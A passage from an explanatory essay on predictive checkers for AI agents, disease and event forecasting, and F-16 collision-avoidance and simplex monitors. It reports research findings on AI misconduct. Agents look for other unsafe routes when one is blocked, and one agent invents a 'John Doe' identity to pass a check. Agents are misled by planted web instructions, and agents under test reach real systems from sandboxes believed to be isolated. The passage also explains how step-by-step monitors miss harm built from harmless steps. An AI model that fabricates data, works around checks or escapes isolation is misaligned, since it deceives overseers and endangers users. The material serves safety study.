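Several models detected noticeably fewer risks beyond the first step, partly because the predictor must guess the agent's next actions as well as their consequences. Repeating the check before every action avoids some of this problem, but the check can come too late if an earlier action has made the harm unavoidable.

### What blocking prevented and what it cost

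Chen and colleagues report the most favourable results. They used a large model, Qwen3-Max, to check an agent based on the older GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, the agent kept to the rules in 99% of tasks, up from 87%, and finished 35%, up from 22%. On WASP, whose web pages contain planted instructions meant to mislead agents, it kept to the rules in 97.6% of tasks, up from 54.8%, and finished 97.6%, up from 63.1%.

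Prediction may not fully explain high compliance. HarmonyGuard, a checker that judges each action only by the current state, reached 93% compliance on OS-Harm. A general safety prompt reached 95%, but agents finished fewer tasks with it.

Prediction should help most with delayed harms, but there is little evidence on these. The published percentages are consistent with 100 tasks, 44 of them with delayed risks. On those 44, the agent broke the rules in three without a check and in none with SafePred. Chen and colleagues report a 35% success rate for SafePred on these tasks, the same as its overall rate, but their overall and short-term results together imply 25% (11 of 44). Without a check, the agent succeeded on 10 of the 44.

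Zhao and colleagues tested the same kind of check with four newer agents, each of which also served as its own predictor. On digital workflows, scored from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, with blocking | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
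| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Safety improved for all four agents, but three of them completed less of their work. The models also had to process 6.3 times as much text because of the checks. On household tasks, the share completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three.

When the four agents could choose whether to consult the predictor and whether to follow it, the safety score fell for two and rose slightly for the other two. One agent published material without checking further after the predictor forecast zero risk. A forecast that misses a danger can therefore cause harm by making an agent more willing to act.

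Zhao and colleagues then kept the predictor's decisions to block but replaced its explanations with irrelevant text. The Qwen agent's safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. The explanations seem to have helped the agent find another way to complete its tasks, whereas blocking alone was enough to keep it safe.

The most extreme version reversed the predictions, so the check allowed actions predicted to be risky and blocked those predicted to be safe. The safety score was 90.1, higher than with the normal check, but task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that can do very little breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a measure of task completion.

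### The limits of checking one step at a time

The finding that Dantas and colleagues consider most consequential concerns checks that blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. It comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who tested two small language models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A second call to the same model compared each proposed action with the written rules, without predicting its effects. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

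| Agent and setting | Safely, no check | Safely, with check | With a breach, no check | With a breach, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Safe completion was just as rare without the check, so blocking did not cause the low figures. The 94% also comes from one model in one setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. The study does show that a checker can stop most of the breaches it examines while nearly every finished task still contains a breach.

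In the shop, most breaches by that model involved invented data. In one run without a check, a customer did not want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted this as proof of identity. A checker that only reads text cannot easily distinguish an invented identifier from a real one. A simple program proposed by Sah and colleagues would need no world model to reject any identifier that did not come from an earlier lookup.

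Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest grade of certainty because no one has repeated the study. They give the same grade to seven of the nine main claims in their survey. They attribute the result to agents looking for other unsafe routes when a check blocks the first one. If a check blocks 94% of unsafe attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts would get past it 46% of the time.

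However accurate it is, a checker can also miss harm that results from a series of harmless steps, because it checks each action before the agent has decided on the next ones. For example, an agent may be allowed to save a customer list in a folder and to share that folder with a supplier, which together would give the supplier the list. Checking the whole plan in advance would catch this, but agents usually plan as they go.

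### Trying the action in a copy

Predictions about software are easier to test than weather forecasts in two ways. A five-day forecast takes five days to score, but the direct result of a command usually appears within seconds. A database can also list every record an action changed, while forecasters have to reconstruct the weather from scattered measurements.

Current tests do not make full use of this. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model grades each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. A prediction that left out the disabled backup account could still score well on most of these. Comparing the predicted list of changed records with the actual one would reveal the omission.

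Operators can often try an action in a copy of the system, called a sandbox, before running it on the real one. In the deletion example, if the copy included the company's automated rules, the backup account would be disabled there almost immediately. Nobody would need to foresee this, but a person or program would still have to recognise that it mattered.

Copies also solve much of the problem of censored outcomes, because an operator can run a blocked action in the copy and see whether the block was justified. If the system is easy to copy, the operator could run thousands of these trials overnight. Weather services and traffic engineers cannot do anything comparable.

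Zhao and colleagues tried this with the Qwen agent, replacing the predictions with the results of running each action in a copy. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. Task completion was 78.3, about four points lower. The copy tested only one action at a time, and only against the available safety checks. A copy that stopped a second after the deletion would also miss the backup that fails that night.

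Being able to undo an action reduces the need to predict its effects. Many systems keep deleted records for a month, and programmers can return to earlier versions of their files. But restoring the contractor's record would not create the backups the company had missed in the meantime.

### What a copy leaves out

Websites and programs change without notice. ECMWF tried out its new analyses first, but the operator of a software agent usually cannot do that with a new version of a site or program. A predictor trained on last month's version may be wrong, with high confidence, about what a button does today, and a copy of the software made last month may be out of date in the same way.

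People can also plant instructions on a web page to mislead an agent, as the WASP tests assume, and a predictor that reads the same page may be misled too.

Some actions have effects outside the system. An agent can delete a draft, but it cannot make a customer forget an email it has sent. The same is true of published personal data. A copy of the system is least useful for predicting these effects. Testers have to cut it off from the outside world to avoid sending real messages, so they cannot see how real customers would react.

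The assumption that a copy is separate from real systems can be wrong. In 2026, agents under test reached real outside systems from environments that their developers had believed were isolated. Anyone who tries dangerous actions in a copy is relying on a model of what the copy is connected to, and that model has to be tested before the actions are tried.

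## Forecasts of epidemics and world events

Nobody can test an action on a copy of a country, as a company can with its software, to see how people will behave in an epidemic. But health agencies count the sick every week, so forecasters can soon score their predictions, nearly as easily as they could for the weather. Unlike the weather, an epidemic depends on how people react to the disease, to news about it and sometimes to the forecast itself.

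### Estimating flu from searches

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, collects weekly reports from doctors on the share of their patients with flu-like symptoms. In the 2000s these figures came out with a lag of one to two weeks. In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate the same share within about a day. It did not forecast future flu levels, but it was an early learned model of how a whole population behaves.

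Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they built it. They took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and tested each one separately, to see how closely its share of all searches had followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. Adding together the best 45 gave the closest match to weeks held back from the fitting. All 45 concerned flu or related illnesses, although nobody had told the program anything about flu. Further down the ranking came high school basketball and, in 81st place, "oscar nominations", which are popular at the same time of year as flu. The final model was a single equation:

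logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of the 45 searches, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The two β values come from fitting the equation to past data, and ε is the error.

The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures over 42 later weeks that the researchers had not used to fit it. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that worried healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates up. They intended the system to prompt further investigation, not to replace the CDC's reports.

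Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, later compared the live estimates with official records. The table shows the share of visits for flu-like illness in the worst week of three epidemics:

| Epidemic | Official figure | Google's live estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 pandemic, United States | 2.7% | 1.5% |
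| Spring 2009 pandemic, New York | 14.3% | 1.4% |
| Winter 2012–13, United States | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Google Flu Trends almost entirely missed the spring wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google had used data from ordinary winters to choose which searches to track, and Olson and colleagues suggest that the pandemic's unusual season and the different ages of its victims may have contributed to the miss. Google then fitted a new version to data that included the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. This version reproduced most of the spring wave in hindsight, but it overestimated the 2012–13 peak by 74%. Its weekly estimates still rose and fell with the official ones that winter (R², the square of the correlation, was 0.90), so checking only the correlation would have missed the error.

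News coverage of a bad flu season probably led more healthy people to search. That can't be the whole explanation, because Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google had also changed its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting further searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Either change could have increased searches about flu even if no more people had flu. A similar change affected the input data of ECMWF's learned weather model in 2026, but its developers had tested the model on the new data beforehand.

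The failure of Google Flu Trends was also easier to prevent than its reputation suggests. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that the CDC's first figure for each week is itself an estimate, which changes as late reports arrive. Google's mean squared error, measured against the final figures, was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures when 2012–13 is excluded, and 33 times as large in 2012–13. A simple correction, using the previous three weeks of both sets of figures, cut Google's error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first figures, which came out later.

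Frequent scoring protects users only if someone acts on the scores. The CDC's weekly reports showed how far off Flu Trends had been, and one week's error was a good guide to the next week's. But Google revised the model only in 2009, 2013 and 2014, and closed the service in 2015 without giving reasons.

### Weekly scores in a pandemic

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect and score forecasts. Every week, research groups and companies submitted forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the coming weeks, and the hub combined them into an ensemble. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the hub had collected 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022.

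Each forecast gave several ranges, such as one that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. The main score was the weighted interval score, and *The influence of ensemble size and composition* explains that it favours ranges that are calibrated and narrow. For a 95% range, the penalty is 2.5% of the width plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside. The penalty for a range of 800 to 1,200 cases is therefore 10 points if 1,000 cases occur and 110 if 1,300 do. The score combines the penalties for all the ranges with the error of the median forecast. As with the CRPS, forecasters do best on average by stating their actual uncertainty.

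The hub also scored a baseline forecast that the coming weeks would be like the latest one, with uncertainty based on past week-to-week changes. A model that can't beat this baseline adds no useful information to the latest count.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed forecasts of deaths up to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. Of the 27 models they compared with a baseline, 18 beat it. The ensemble did best, with 39% less error than the baseline, and its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time. It was seldom the best forecast for a given week and place, but it was the only one that beat the baseline in every state.

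Cases proved much harder to forecast. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that only seven of 22 models beat a baseline that always predicted no change at state level. The forecasts were worst when case numbers were changing fast. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the forecasts' 95% ranges. Models mostly forecast too few cases during growth and too many during decline. The baseline beat most models in both phases because its ranges were wider.

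Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by some weeks, and most of the death models used case counts. Cases have no such early signal. Forecasting them requires anticipating new variants, official restrictions and people's own caution, but only three of the 26 case models in the study assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period.

The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021 because real-time scoring had repeatedly shown that their stated ranges were too narrow. In the last set it posted, for the start of the Omicron wave, reported cases fell outside the 95% range in most places, even for forecasts made one week ahead. Scoring did show officials when to stop relying on the forecasts, but only after the forecasts had failed in several waves, each time when hospitals most needed them.

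Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts, but these also provide less evidence about turning points than their number suggests, because they cover only 73 weeks and a few large waves. Cases in neighbouring states tend to rise together, so there are perhaps three or four independent examples of a sudden national surge. Scoring only the turning points would favour models that keep predicting sudden changes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma, as Cramer and colleagues note.

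In the CDC's FluSight project, each week about 30 academic and industry teams forecast flu hospital admissions (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*). In the 2024–25 season, the teams forecast one to three weeks ahead for 53 places, and 38 models submitted enough forecasts to be evaluated (*Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*).

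One of them was Influpaint, a learned model that fills in the coming weeks of a season much as image software fills in the missing part of a picture. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that in 2023–24 it came 24th of 27 models on the weighted interval score, and its 90% ranges contained only 72% of outcomes. After changes to the method, it came first of 36 in 2024–25, but 11th on the relative score, which adjusts for how difficult each team's forecasts were. Each place usually has one main flu epidemic a year, so a model's ranking for a season may depend heavily on how well it happened to suit that epidemic.

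### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, an epidemic forecast can change the outcome it predicts, because a forecast of many infections may persuade people to stay at home. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If the forecaster ignores this influence, its effect looks like ordinary distribution shift, which forecasters usually address by retraining the model on new data.

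Suppose a town would have 1,000 cases a week if nobody published a forecast, and every two forecast cases persuade people to take enough care to prevent one:

cases = 1,000 − 0.5 × forecast

The town's health department first forecasts 1,000, the number from past records. People take care and only 500 cases occur. The department then forecasts 500, people relax, and there are 750. Its next forecasts are 750, 625 and about 688, and they settle near 667. At that point the forecast is correct, because 1,000 − 0.5 × 667 is about 667. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. In their notation, a model θ* is stable if

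θ* = argmin E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*)

D(θ*) is the distribution of outcomes when model θ* is in use, ℓ measures error, and E is the average. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged.

Retraining reaches the stable point in this example because each forecast's distance from 667 is half that of the one before. If people respond more strongly than one for one, the distance grows. Suppose each forecast case prevents 1.2 real ones. The stable forecast is then about 455, since 1,000 − 1.2 × 455 is about 455. Even if the department starts nearby, at 500, forecasting the latest outcome each time takes it further away:

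| Method | Successive forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response of 0.5, forecast the latest outcome | 1,000, 500, 750, 625, 688 | Settles near 667 |
| Response of 1.2, forecast the latest outcome | 500, 400, 520, 376, 549 | Ends up alternating between 0 and 1,000 |
| Response of 1.2, forecast the average of all outcomes so far | 500, 400, 460, 456, 455 | Settles near 455 |

The last row shows that the method of retraining matters as much as the strength of the response. More generally, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learning method leads to stability, however people respond, if its total error stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The stable result may be a random mixture of models instead of a single one. But the averaging in the table works only because people respond in the same way every week. In a real epidemic,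 people may grow tired of warnings, and the outbreak may end before the forecasts settle.

A stable forecast is also not necessarily useful. The forecast of 1,000 was wrong by 500, but it halved the number of cases. The correct forecast of 667 leaves 167 more people ill, so scoring a health department only on accuracy would push it towards the worse result.

Forecasts can also bring about the outcome they predict. Suppose a regulator publishes the probability that each of a group of shaky banks will fail. If it says 10%, depositors stay calm and one bank in ten fails, so the forecast is calibrated and its Brier score is 0.09. If it says 100%, depositors withdraw their money, every bank fails and the Brier score is a perfect 0. Both forecasts match the outcomes they produce, but the one that made every bank fail scores better. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*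 (2025) also questions whether predictions are valuable when they shape the events they match. Repeatedly retraining a model on outcomes it influences can also make it less accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest error, measured after the world has responded to its predictions. Each round uses only data produced under the current model, so it cannot show what would have happened under a different one.

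Nobody has measured how much the COVID-19 forecasts changed people's behaviour, though Cramer and colleagues mention that they may have. If people had heeded forecasts of a surge, fewer cases would have followed than predicted. In growing epidemics the models predicted too few cases, so responses to the forecasts were probably not the main reason the models failed. Such responses may partly explain why the models predicted too many cases in shrinking epidemics, but extending an old trend would also produce that error.

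### AI systems that forecast the news

Unlike epidemic models, which predict a few numbers, large language models can attempt almost any question about the future, so they are the closest thing to a general model of world events. A typical system searches the news, gathers data and estimates the probability of an event, such as some American state restricting the building of data centres by September. After the deadline, the test's organisers compare the probability with what happened.

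Testing such systems on past events is unreliable. A weather model trained on data up to 2022 cannot have seen the weather of 2023, but a language model learns from so much text that few people can be sure what it contains. If asked about last year's election, the model may recall the result or find it through a web search. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids this problem by asking only questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are submitted. The organisers keep adding new questions, so developers cannot train on the answers.

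The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a similar test, FutureEval, alongside tournaments in which developers enter automated forecasters. When Metaculus (2026) launched it in February, its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems, which it projected would pass them by mid-2027. Progress has been faster than that. In July the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

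Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. Specialist firms make the strongest systems, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

These results deserve some caution. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the specialist firms, compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. Parity on ForecastBench means that the scores were statistically indistinguishable, which can also happen when a test is too small to detect a real difference. Suppose two forecasters have average Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.12, and the gap between them varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. On 100 questions, the gap equals its standard error, and it takes 400 questions for the gap to be twice its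 standard error. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier Metaculus contests in which a combination of the best AI systems faced about ten experts on around 100 questions. Winning a cup also takes some luck when hundreds of people and programs enter, though three places in the top five are harder to attribute to chance.

### What the public record leaves out

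Tests like these are the closest thing open environments have to the daily scoring of weather forecasts. They cover wars, elections, prices and laws, the developer doesn't control the answers, and anyone can check the forecasts' calibration. They also run continuously, so the scores would show a drop in accuracy after an upheaval. An AI system that did badly on them would be a poor choice for predicting the effects of actions in the same world.

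A good score would be much weaker evidence that a model can be trusted as a gatekeeper. Organisers need questions that a public source will settle, and entrants need time to answer them, so most questions concern widely reported events over weeks or months. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticises ForecastBench for asking about chess players' ratings and the Metaculus series for asking about podcast rankings. Skill at these questions may carry over to other subjects, but it is little evidence that a model can predict whether a deleted record will stop tonight's backups. Newspapers don't report such events, and the relevant facts are inside one company's system. The company could write its own questions, but it would then have to collect its own record of forecasts and outcomes.

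Forecasting contests also have too few questions to check forecasts of rare harms. By the rule of three, checking a forecast chance of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such forecasts in which the event never happens. The earlier Metaculus contests used about 300 questions of all kinds.

A gatekeeper also has to predict the effects of an action, but most of these questions ask only what will happen. Even conditional questions, such as "If the central bank cuts interest rates, will unemployment rise?", are an imperfect test of that ability. If the bank leaves rates alone, nobody can score the answer, just as nobody can score predictions about the actions a gatekeeper blocks. If the bank does cut rates, the score can still mislead, because central banks often cut when they expect trouble. A forecaster may be right that unemployment tends to rise after a cut even if the cut itself saves jobs.

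About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, FRI found that AI systems were also markedly less accurate on conditional questions. The specialists interviewed for the article thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions, but expected gradual improvement. FRI is preparing a new test.

A forecaster's accuracy may also make its later record less reliable, because people are more likely to act on forecasts they trust. Metaculus hopes its work will help people decide when to trust AI forecasts. If governments and investors act on these forecasts, the forecasts will start to change the events they predict, and later scores will partly measure how people respond.

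Researchers can use randomised trials to score predictions about actions. Forecasters could predict how large an effect a new school programme or medicine will have before the trial's results are published. The results would show what the action did, and nobody could have read the answer in advance. This could work for many ordinary policies and products, but not for actions too dangerous to try.

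## An aircraft system that overrides the pilot to avoid the ground

Since 2014 the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters. When the system predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground, it overrides the pilot, pulls the jet up and then returns control. Years of daily scores, which built trust in weather models, could not justify giving Auto GCAS this control because the crashes it prevents are too rare.

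Pilots sometimes fly undamaged jets into the ground because they have fainted in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too hard on something else. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) reports that such crashes killed more US Air Force fighter pilots than any other kind of accident. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which an unconscious pilot couldn't respond to. The warnings also had to come early enough for a pilot to react, so many were false alarms, and pilots learned to ignore them.

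### The last safe moment

Auto GCAS repeats the same steps throughout a flight:

1. It predicts the path the jet would take if it began to recover now, by rolling upright and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).
2. It finds the jet's position on a stored terrain map and selects an area ahead, usually fan-shaped. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each.
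3. It compares the predicted path with these high points. If the path touches the ground anywhere, the flight controls carry out the recovery.
4. Once the jet is on a safe path, the pilot has control again.

Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second, so it loses about 141 metres of height a second. If rolling upright takes two seconds, the jet loses about 280 metres during the roll and another 290 during the pull-up, so it needs about 570 metres to recover. At 1,500 metres above flat ground the system does nothing, because the pilot may be diving on purpose. It would act six or seven seconds later, when the jet's height has fallen to those 570 metres plus a small buffer.

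The system has to predict the result of only one manoeuvre, its own recovery. It can wait until that recovery is about to become impossible, so it doesn't need to model what the pilot will do next.

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

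### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers required Auto GCAS, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's mission and to prevent collisions. If a recovery might endanger the jet, for example because a component has failed, the system stays inactive.

This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and they would soon do so if it kept taking over needlessly. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms contributed most to their trust. To avoid false alarms, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground and begin the recovery by hand when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. This showed the earliest moment at which pilots would accept an automatic recovery. The system has to act between that moment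 and the last one at which the jet could still clear the ground, a period called the "nuisance budget".

Test pilots also wanted to be able to override the recovery at any time. At first they could, but the test team found that pushing the controls the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes a member of the team as saying that a total override would have reduced the protection.

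Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly as before.

### More than 1,600 recoveries

A first version in the 1980s measured only the height of the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. Developers switched to digital maps in 1992 and demonstrated the system on an ordinary F-16 in 1998, but the hardware was then too expensive. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in an Air Force magazine, describes a further delay caused by poor accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and doctor, found that the study behind the decision to halt the programme listed accidents without the number of hours flown. When he added the hours, the pattern of ground collisions became clear.

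The main flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and more than 141 hours. Shapiro counts 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010), the pilots flew the kinds of dive that typically end in F-16 crashes. They also flew low over deserts, peaks and canyons to check for needless recoveries. On the last flight the jet flew low enough to kick up dust, and the system did not intervene.

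The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in autumn 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it, reported that it had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020. AFRL's later page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

Twelve saves alone would be weak evidence, because a system that worked in 12 of 12 emergencies could still have a failure rate of up to 22%. The 1,670 test recoveries lower that limit to about 0.2% by the rule of three, but only for emergencies like the ones the testers flew. The saves are also easier to count than a gatekeeper's successes, because when a jet with an unconscious pilot is seconds from the ground, investigators can work out what would have happened without the recovery.

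### What took the place of a long record

The tests were convincing because the system does one thing, and testers could trigger it on purpose. Pilots repeatedly flew a real F-16 toward real terrain and let the system rescue them. In Parker's terms, they tested its adequacy in the type of use the Air Force wanted it for.

The model was also easy to get right. Engineers built it from the jet's known performance and a digital map, and did not fit it to past crashes. It predicts only the few seconds of the recovery, over terrain that doesn't move. A buffer can cover moderate errors. In the example of the 45-degree dive, the jet would lose about 40 more metres of height if its pull-up were 10% weaker than predicted. Engineers were still adjusting the predictions and buffers after 2010, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

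The recovery manoeuvre is safe almost everywhere the jet flies, because climbing away from the ground takes it into empty air. Pilots train to make the same climb themselves, which the test pilots said helped them trust the manoeuvre.

Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent than collisions with the ground, because another aircraft moves and its pilot makes decisions. Preventing them also requires a new source of information. By 2017, AFRL had developed and flight-tested a system that covers both kinds of collision, but it reported that the system could not enter service without a suitable data link for jets to share their positions, speeds and altitudes.

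### A simple controller behind a capable one

Auto GCAS belongs to the same family of designs as the simplex architecture, which backs up a capable but untrusted controller with a simple, trusted one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers first used the architecture to test new control software on dangerous equipment. In the F-16, the pilot takes the place of the high-performance controller.

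The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. They therefore distinguish acceptable states from safe ones. Let A be the set of acceptable states, such as every position short of the wall. Let B be a set of states in which the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely, such as standing still. A state x is safe if

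φ(t, x) ∈ A for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ B

Here φ(t, x) is the state the system reaches after the backup controller has run for time t from x, and T is the time allowed for reaching B. So for the car, the braking distance must be shorter than the distance to the wall.

The definition does not mention the high-performance controller, so the check gets no harder as that controller becomes more complicated, and engineers need not repeat their work when someone replaces it. This makes the design attractive for AI systems that nobody can inspect. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as separating capability from authority, so the learned controller may propose anything, but its power to act depends on the check.

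The guarantee still depends on a model. Hobbs and colleagues note that it no longer holds when the real system departs significantly from the model's equations, and that predictions of a recovery tend to become less accurate the longer the recovery takes.

### Keeping a way back

An ordinary simplex design needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement by checking each backup plan while the system runs:

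1. The AI proposes a command.
2. A backup planner adds further commands that should bring the system to a safe state, such as braking and standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If every state along the way is acceptable, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence fails, or the simulation takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the last sequence it stored.

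The monitor always keeps a plan that it has already found safe. If it starts with such a plan and its checks are correct, the system stays safe whatever the AI and the backup planner propose. A monitor that rejected every proposal would also keep the system safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the AI keeps full control if its commands always allow a return to safety and the other parts work perfectly.

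This check can allow useful actions that a stricter gatekeeper would block. In the city power example, the gatekeeper blocked the AI from cutting the gas plant's output from 200 to 100 MW because the load on the transmission line might reach 520 MW within half an hour, above its limit of 500. Suppose the load can't rise by more than 5 MW a minute, and the plant can add 10 MW a minute after a two-minute delay. If the monitor restarts the plant when the load reaches 480 MW, the load will peak at 490 MW at most. The cut is then safe, and the model has to predict only a few minutes of demand correctly.

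This plan would fail if conditions changed suddenly. If a storm lowered the line's limit to 400 MW while the line was carrying 450, the plant would need at least seven minutes to bring the load down, including the delay. The monitor would have to account for the possibility of such a storm before allowing the cut.

### Learned controllers under supervision

Mehmood and colleagues tested their design in simulation on F-16s steered by neural networks. When 15 jets crossed a circle at once without the monitor, two collided. With it, all 15 got across and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

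Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests on a real aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the margin left before the backup could no longer keep the jet within its limits, and β sets how early the blending starts. λ is close to 0 when there is plenty of margin, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 when the margin reaches zero, which gives the backup full control. In most of the tests, the limits were on height and position, and the backup was a level 180-degree turn.

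During five flights in September 2024, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and Guardrails completed all 14 test scenarios. The force on the pilot exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the jet responds to commands with a slight lag. The model behind these results is very simple. It treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. Guardrails could also supervise an AI pilot, but a human flew these tests.

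In both projects the monitor relies on written equations, not a learned model. *GURU* (2026) applies the simplex pattern to teams of learned agents in engineering and operations. It likewise falls back on validated solvers, and a rules engine decides when to switch. These results support using a conventional monitor to check a learned controller, but they do not show that a learned world model could be the monitor.

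Some checks can't avoid learned parts, however. Auto GCAS needs only the jet's own measurements and a map, but a monitor for a driverless car has to recognise other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, say this is difficult without machine learning and recommend using varied methods and several layers of defence. Variety matters because copies of the same learned component tend to fail together, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). That paper proposes that learned and safety-checked components perceive the surroundings together, which could reduce needless fallbacks but also makes the two less separate.

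### Which actions have a way back

A jet approaches the ground gradually, so its monitor can check the margin repeatedly, but an AI agent can go from a safe state to an irrecoverable one with a single command. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that change cloud computing systems. These agents make mistakes about meaning, such as choosing the wrong server to delete, and the check happens once, before the change. The paper proposes a gate for such changes but acknowledges that the gate's assurance remains probabilistic.

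How well an AI agent can recover depends on the action:

| Action | Possible fallback | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a program under version control | Restore the earlier version | Someone has already used the faulty one |
| Cutting a gas plant's output | Raise it again | The line loses capacity faster than the plant recovers |
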